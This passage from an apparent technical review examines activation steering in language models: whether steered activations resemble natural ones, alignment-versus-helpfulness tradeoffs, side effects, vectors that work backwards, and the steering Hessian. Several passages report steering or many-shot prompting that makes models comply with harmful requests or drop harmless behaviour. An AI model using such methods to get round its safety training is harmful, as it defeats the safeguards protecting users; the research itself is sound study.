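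The proof compares the activations for every pair of prompts. Let g(Θ) be the squared distance between the steered activation of one prompt and the natural activation of another, as a function of the model's weights Θ. If the model uses smooth nonlinear functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of lying in. For example, x² − 2 is zero at only two numbers, and a random real number has probability zero of being either. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which g isn't zero, so g isn't zero everywhere. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that the two activations match for even one pair is also zero. The proof uses random initial weights, and an earlier result extends it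 to models after a finite number of training steps.

The theorem covers random steering vectors and, under mild conditions on the prompts used to make them, differences between average activations. If someone chooses a vector specifically to turn one prompt's activation into another's, the activations match at one position but almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. Its construction also adds learned position vectors to the token vectors, as GPT-2 does. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the experiments encode position differently, so the proof would need some adaptation to cover them.

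#### No exact match, but perhaps a close one

The theorem applies to any nonzero edit, even one of length 10⁻¹⁰ that nobody could detect in the output, so it doesn't show that steered activations are far from natural ones. Counting prompts can't show this either. GPT-2-XL has about 50,000 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at a time, which allows roughly 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ prompts. If their activations were spread evenly, there would be enough to cover every combination of about 1,000 values in each of the 1,600 entries, so every activation within their range would be very close to a natural one. Real activations are certainly not spread evenly, and experiments are needed to measure how far steered activations are from the nearest natural ones. Mishra and colleagues leave this for future work.

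Their own experiments suggest that the distance is large for ordinary steering. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered the prompts from unedited activations in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. With steered activations, it failed at the first token, where even the closest token was clearly too far away. When they took the closest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering.

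This search considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so another experiment tested longer ones. It placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Prompting and steering can thus produce similar behavior through different activations, and a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to the other.

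This result means that any Lipschitz constant or derivative estimated on prompts describes activations other than the steered ones. The difference may hardly matter if the edit is short and stays inside a flat region, but an estimate from the starting point can be badly wrong if the edit crosses an edge, as in the logistic curve example. The estimate can be wrong even when steered activations match the average statistics of natural ones, because the layers respond differently to Gaussian and shuffled activations than to natural ones. However, steering from English to Chinese moved activations into the basin that contains activations from Chinese text, where measurements on Chinese prompts may be a good guide. Researchers can avoid relying on such resemblance by computing the same derivatives at the steered activations and at points along the way.

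## Steering studies of how behavior changes with the size of the edit

The experiments in the previous section compare edits in many directions, but someone steering a model has usually chosen one direction and must decide how far to push. Steering studies therefore increase the strength of a chosen vector in steps and measure the intended behavior, other behaviors and general ability. The intended behavior usually changes before the damage becomes serious, which leaves a range of useful strengths. That range varies between vectors, models and prompts, and on some prompts the behavior moves the wrong way.

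### Linear gains and quadratic losses

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives how fast alignment improves and helpfulness declines as r, the length of the vector added at each steered layer, increases. Alignment is the average score of the model's answers when a desired answer counts as +1 and an undesired one as −1. Helpfulness is the probability that the model answers an unrelated question correctly.

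The alignment theorem assumes that the edits move the final activation in a direction that separates desired from undesired answers by a margin Δ. If alignment without steering is B₀, then

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + artanh B₀),

where λ relates the steering strength to the size of the change in the final activation. Since artanh B is half the log odds of a desired answer, the odds grow by a factor of at least e^(2Δλ) per unit of strength. With Δλ = 1, a 25% chance of a desired answer rises to at least 71% at r = 1 and 95% at r = 2. The gain is roughly linear until one kind of answer becomes almost certain. This is a proof that steering works, but the assumption that every desired answer gains on every undesired one does most of the work.

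For helpfulness, the theorem assumes that the edits shift the logits of the likeliest answers to an unrelated question at random. Some wrong answers gain and others lose, so the first-order effects tend to cancel. The exponential in the softmax prevents them from cancelling completely. If the logits of two equally likely wrong answers move by +x and −x, their combined weight grows by a factor of (e^x + e^(−x))/2, or about 1 + x²/2. The theorem states that

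P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a(1 − ε)(1 + ½c²r²)].

Here P₀ is the helpfulness without steering, c is the amount of noise per unit of strength, a is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the question, and ε is the total probability of all answers outside the T most likely. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for T = 10.

This is an upper limit on helpfulness, so it shows that enough steering must reduce helpfulness but doesn't limit how far it falls. The limit can also start well above the true value. With P₀ = 60%, a = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, it is 87% at r = 0 and falls to 60% only at r = 5.2. Below that strength, the theorem allows helpfulness to rise, stay the same or drop to zero.

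Wolf and colleagues measured how alignment and test performance changed with steering strength in Llama 2 13B and its chat version. They steered the base model toward harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat model away from them. Alignment followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the average score. At that strength, the probability of correct answers on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, had fallen only moderately. Performance on a coding test peaked near zero strength.

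The shapes of the curves match the theory better than the constants do. Fitting the alignment curves gave values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while direct estimates from the final activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. At a strength of 2.5, the direct estimates guarantee that the odds of the targeted behavior grow by at least a factor of 1.6 to 7.4, depending on the estimate, while the fitted values imply a factor of at least 12. The larger gains are consistent with the direct estimates, which give only a lower bound, but the fitted curve then describes how these models behave without guaranteeing it.

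### How the probabilities of individual tokens change

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, obtain similar rates from a simplified language model. Its logits are a matrix times the activation, it has learned its training data perfectly, and every context belongs to one concept. The steering vector is the average activation for contexts of the target concept minus the average for other contexts. Adding r times this vector changes the probability of token z to

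p_r(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(rM(z)),

where M(z) is the average log probability of z in the first set of contexts minus that in the second. A token's probability rises as long as its M(z) is above the current average of M. That average itself rises with r, so most tokens become more likely, reach a peak and then become less likely. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining.

The table shows this for three tokens with M = 0, 1 and 2, where the last two belong to the target concept.

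| Strength | Other token (M = 0) | Target token (M = 1) | Target token (M = 2) | Target concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% | 99.6% |

Raising the steering strength from 3 to 5 makes the concept only slightly more present in the model's output but removes most of the output's variety. A score that only checks whether the concept is present would not detect the lost variety.

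The general damage is the increase in the average loss on the training data. Because the simplified model is perfectly trained, this increase equals the average KL divergence from the original to the steered next-token probabilities. For small r, it is ½r² times the variance of M. The variance argument for the softmax also shows that the increase is at most r²R²/8 nats at every strength, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest M. This limit applies only to the simplified model.

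Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, because of layer normalization, a real transformer's logits approach fixed values as the steering strength grows, whatever the prompt. The curve must therefore flatten, and at extreme strengths the output stops changing and no longer depends on the prompt. This conflicts with the idea that alignment always approaches +1. For example, if the limiting logits give the desired answers a log-odds advantage of 3, their probability levels off at about 95%.

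They tested these predictions on eleven models. For each steering strength, they sampled 32 continuations of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. How often it was present mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In some cases punctuation became the most likely token instead, and the text degenerated. The loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero strength, rose roughly quadratically at first and then leveled off.

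An S-shaped curve can arise without the flat basins described earlier. In the simplified model, the logits change steadily from the start, but the probability of an initially unlikely concept barely changes at first. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by measuring logits, but not by counting how often the concept appears.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts overall performance. This follows if the unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss, but a model rarely has the lowest possible loss on every task. On a task where it doesn't, performance can change in proportion to r, and a weak edit may improve it.

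### Side effects on other behaviors

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that some weak edits raised the MMLU score of Gemma-2-2B. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, as expected if the effect were linear.

One study compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using up to 500 concepts and 14 strengths per method. Another model rated how clearly each response expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The study measured side effects as the average decline in eleven other scores, each rescaled to a common range. Greater strength generally increased both the concept score and the side effects. The method A-PSR, which learns a vector for every layer and adapts its strength to each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

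Yang and colleagues found that no activation method expressed concepts more strongly than a written instruction without also causing larger side effects. This held in more than 99.8% of the million random weightings of the measures they drew, and in 89–92% when they favored weightings that put most of the weight on a few measures.

They also kept each method's strength fixed and switched the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the average changes in Gemma-2-2B's scores relative to the unsteered model in the same language. All three scores run from 0 to 2, and "relevance" measures how well the reply addresses the prompt.

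| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (vectors generated by a second network) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
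| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

With the difference of means, the intended effect was the same in both settings, but the side effects more than doubled. A strength that seems safe on English prompts may therefore be too high elsewhere, even though the edit has the same length. The scores are somewhat noisy. In an earlier validation of the same judging method, the model's ratings correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as two people's ratings did with each other.

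In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied side effects that occur before the text breaks down. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that did not produce degenerate text and tested five strengths within it. A judge scored every reply from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors, such as conciseness and thoroughness.

Steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant change over the whole range of steering strengths was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse replies, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects.

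The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. The angle between two steering vectors is the same whichever one is applied, so it can't predict such pairs. On behaviors left out of the fitting, the best measure of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

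Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how an edit changes a later layer and applying a probe for each behavior there. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Because it ranks effects without estimating their size, it can help researchers choose what to test but can't bound the change in behavior.

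Other recent studies also find that steering reduces coherence. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies had an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and often drifted from the user's request. Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits, but much worse for imitating public figures, which requires knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that replies from Qwen3.6-27B became less coherent as the strength of uniform steering increased. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of safety-related behaviors, unintended changes were largest in social behavior and moral judgment, while reasoning was mostly unaffected.

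### When steering works backwards

A vector can also have the wrong effect on the behavior it targets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to find a direction for deception. The table shows the normalized effect on the model's answers at seven steering strengths. If a vector works, its values should be negative on the left and positive on the right.

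| Direction | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

Steering along the difference of means has the intended effect, but the effect is not proportional to the steering strength. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 increases the effect fivefold, and the same strength in the opposite direction has a much smaller effect. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, has the wrong effect at every strength tested except 2.

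A steering vector that works on average can fail on many inputs. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that standard steering vectors moved behavior the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. An average can hide these failures. If a vector raises the log odds of the desired answer by 1 on 55% of inputs and lowers them by 1 on the other 45%, the average gain is only 0.1, even though the log odds changed by 1 on every input.

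#### Predicting which vectors will work

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict steering success from the activations used to build the vector. They tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the slope of a line relating steering strength to the average logit difference between the desired and undesired answers.

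The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio. This is the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups of examples, divided by the total variance within the groups. Directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples, predicted steerability almost as well. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

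| Predictor | Range over six models | After removing dataset differences | After removing layer differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Separability under random projections | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Number of dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

In artificial data with a known concept direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. A short calculation shows why. If the vector comes from n examples in each group and their noise is independent, the squared cosine between the vector and the true direction is roughly

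1 − 1/(n · ratio).

With a ratio of 0.1, the cosine is about 0.7 for 20 examples per group and about 0.97 for 200. Real pairs often share a prompt, which cancels some of the noise.

Part of the correlation may come from vector length. A longer vector has a higher signal-to-noise ratio and, unless the researchers rescale it, moves the logits further per unit of strength. Directional agreement doesn't depend directly on length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. Steerability is an average slope, so it doesn't measure how many inputs moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that their results are correlations from multiple-choice tests and that a vector with good separation might still make free text less fluent.

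Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reached similar conclusions about reliability after testing Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Writing the training prompts in seven different ways produced vectors that had different directions but were similarly successful. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

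### The steering Hessian

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (October 2026) suggests another possible cause of backward steering: a small part of the vector may lie in directions to which the model is extremely sensitive. Three of the paper's six authors devised the KL budget for steering strength.

They define a loss as −ln p(y), where y is a token that starts a desired answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector. For steering strength r, it has two parts:

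H = r² · E[JᵀCJ + Σ_j (p_j − y_j)∇²z_j], with C = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the edited activation, y_j is 1 for the desired token and 0 for all others, ∇²z_j is the matrix of second derivatives of logit j, and E is the average over prompts. *FishBack* uses the matrix JᵀCJ to estimate the side effects of an edit. The second part comes from the curvature of the layers after the edit and can have either sign. The researchers expect the first part to dominate, so the leading eigenvectors should be the directions in which the next-token probabilities respond most strongly.

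H has about 4,000 rows and columns, so they estimated only some of its eigenvectors, using Lanczos iteration on 12 prompts. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions, respectful replies and refusal. They used three layers for each combination of model and task, for a total of 36 conditions.

The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute eigenvalue, was between 50 and 3,727. The exact values mean little because more iterations find smaller eigenvalues. In one condition, the ratio rose from 766 with 20 iterations to 1,488 with 80. But even the lowest value shows that edits of the same length can have very different second-order effects on the loss.

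The 15 most sensitive directions accounted for only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length. When the researchers steered with only the vector's component along these directions, between 53% and 100% of results went against the intended behavior in each of the 36 conditions. They conclude that the sensitive directions are adversarial and explain much of the vector's misbehavior.

#### How much of the reversal the component inherited

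Curvature alone can't explain a reversal, because uᵀHu is the same for u and −u. Whether a small edit helps or hurts depends on the first derivative. The component comes from the original steering vector, which already had the wrong sign at most layers on three of the four tasks. Since the component is the most influential part of that vector, it probably had the wrong sign there too.

The published rates support this explanation. The original vector had the wrong sign in six of the twelve combinations of model and task. In these six, the component worked backwards on 92% of inputs on average, compared with 76% in the other six. The wrong-sign combinations also account for eleven of the twelve conditions with rates of 95% or more.

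The remaining 76% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The researchers count a result as backward if the model gives the undesired token a higher probability than the desired one. Their formula, as written, doesn't subtract the unsteered difference between the two tokens, so a model that already prefers the undesired token would count as backward even if the edit did nothing. Random directions had rates of 60–86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for the sensitive component are no higher than 86%.

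The researchers also rescaled the component to the length of the whole vector before testing it. A component with 1–5% of the vector's squared length has 10–22% of its length, so rescaling multiplied the component's length by 4.5 to 10 and its second-order effect by 20 to 100. The test therefore doesn't show what the component does at its actual size.

A wrong sign doesn't explain everything, because reversing the vector didn't reliably solve the problem. On the task about misconceptions, the reversed vector did worse than the original in 6 of 10 conditions. The component may disrupt the model whichever way it points. Large positive curvature could explain this, because it increases the loss in both directions once the edit is long enough.

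#### Removing the sensitive component

The practical result is stronger. When the researchers subtracted the component from the steering vector and generated text, the shortened vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions, which covered sentiment, misconceptions and refusal. In Mistral-7B, for example, it raised a sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 at one layer. The researchers repeated the ten misconception conditions with 200 completions each instead of 50, and the shortened vector again did better in every one, by 0.01 to 0.09 points.

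In Llama-3.1-8B, the component held 2.6% of the steering vector's squared length, so removing it shortened the vector by only 1.3%. Yet the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities fell from about 19 nats to roughly a third or a quarter of that. This could happen if the model's output is much more sensitive to the component than to the rest of the vector. For example, if the KL divergence has 100 times as much curvature along the component as along the rest, the component contributes 2.6 units to the second-order effect and the rest contributes 0.97, so removing the component reduces the total by a factor of 3.7.

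The researchers attribute essentially all of the 19 nats to the component because the rescaled component alone produced almost the same divergence. But the remaining vector still produced a quarter to a third of the divergence. Different vectors may also produce similar divergences simply because the effect of steering levels off at such high values.

Removing the component may help mainly because it weakens the steering. The text comparisons used a fixed strength of 3 or 5 for each task, and a divergence of 19 nats suggests that the original vector was far too strong. Comparing the two vectors at equal divergence, or each at its own best strength, would show whether the direction matters as much as the researchers believe. Removing more directions didn't always help, and on the misconception task in Llama, removing 25 gave worse results than leaving the vector unchanged.

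#### What the bounds cover

The paper's theorem limits how much the removal changes the loss. Let v be the original vector, g the gradient of the loss at v, g_S the part of g in the sensitive directions, s the component's share of v's squared length, and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue in absolute terms. The change in loss is then at most

‖g_S‖ · √s · ‖v‖ + ½|λ₁| · s · ‖v‖²,

plus higher-order terms. The theorem doesn't bound those terms, so the inequality is an approximation for small s. It compares two steered models with each other and says nothing about their distance from the unsteered one. It also covers only the average loss on one token at a strength of 1, while the generated texts contained 80 to 150 tokens at strengths of 3 and 5.

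The paper also states that the removal reduces curvature along the vector by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. These factors are ratios of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth, so they compare two worst cases, and the reduction along a given vector can be much smaller. For example, if the removed component has 5% of the vector's squared length and four times the curvature of the rest, removing it lowers the average curvature along the vector by 13% (from 1.15 to 1, taking the curvature of the rest as 1).

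### What a strength sweep can rule out

A strength sweep can disprove a proposed bound, as can a search for disruptive edits. Since KL ≤ ¼‖d‖², where d is the change in the logits, a divergence of 19 nats requires a logit change of length at least 8.7, so any Lipschitz constant that allows less for the tested edit is wrong. The measurements also show that the length of the edit alone can't predict the size of the effect, since a vector only 1.3% shorter produced a third or a quarter of the divergence.

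However, no sweep can establish an upper limit on the change in behavior. Ong and colleagues used up to 96 prompts for each vector, which is enough to measure an average effect well but can miss rare ones. If a vector has a drastic effect on 1% of prompts, there is a 38% chance that none of 96 randomly chosen prompts would show it. Ong and colleagues also excluded strengths that produced degenerate text, and the main plots by Yang and colleagues end where the concept score peaks. Both choices are sensible for comparing useful settings, but they omit the strengths where the largest changes are likely to occur.
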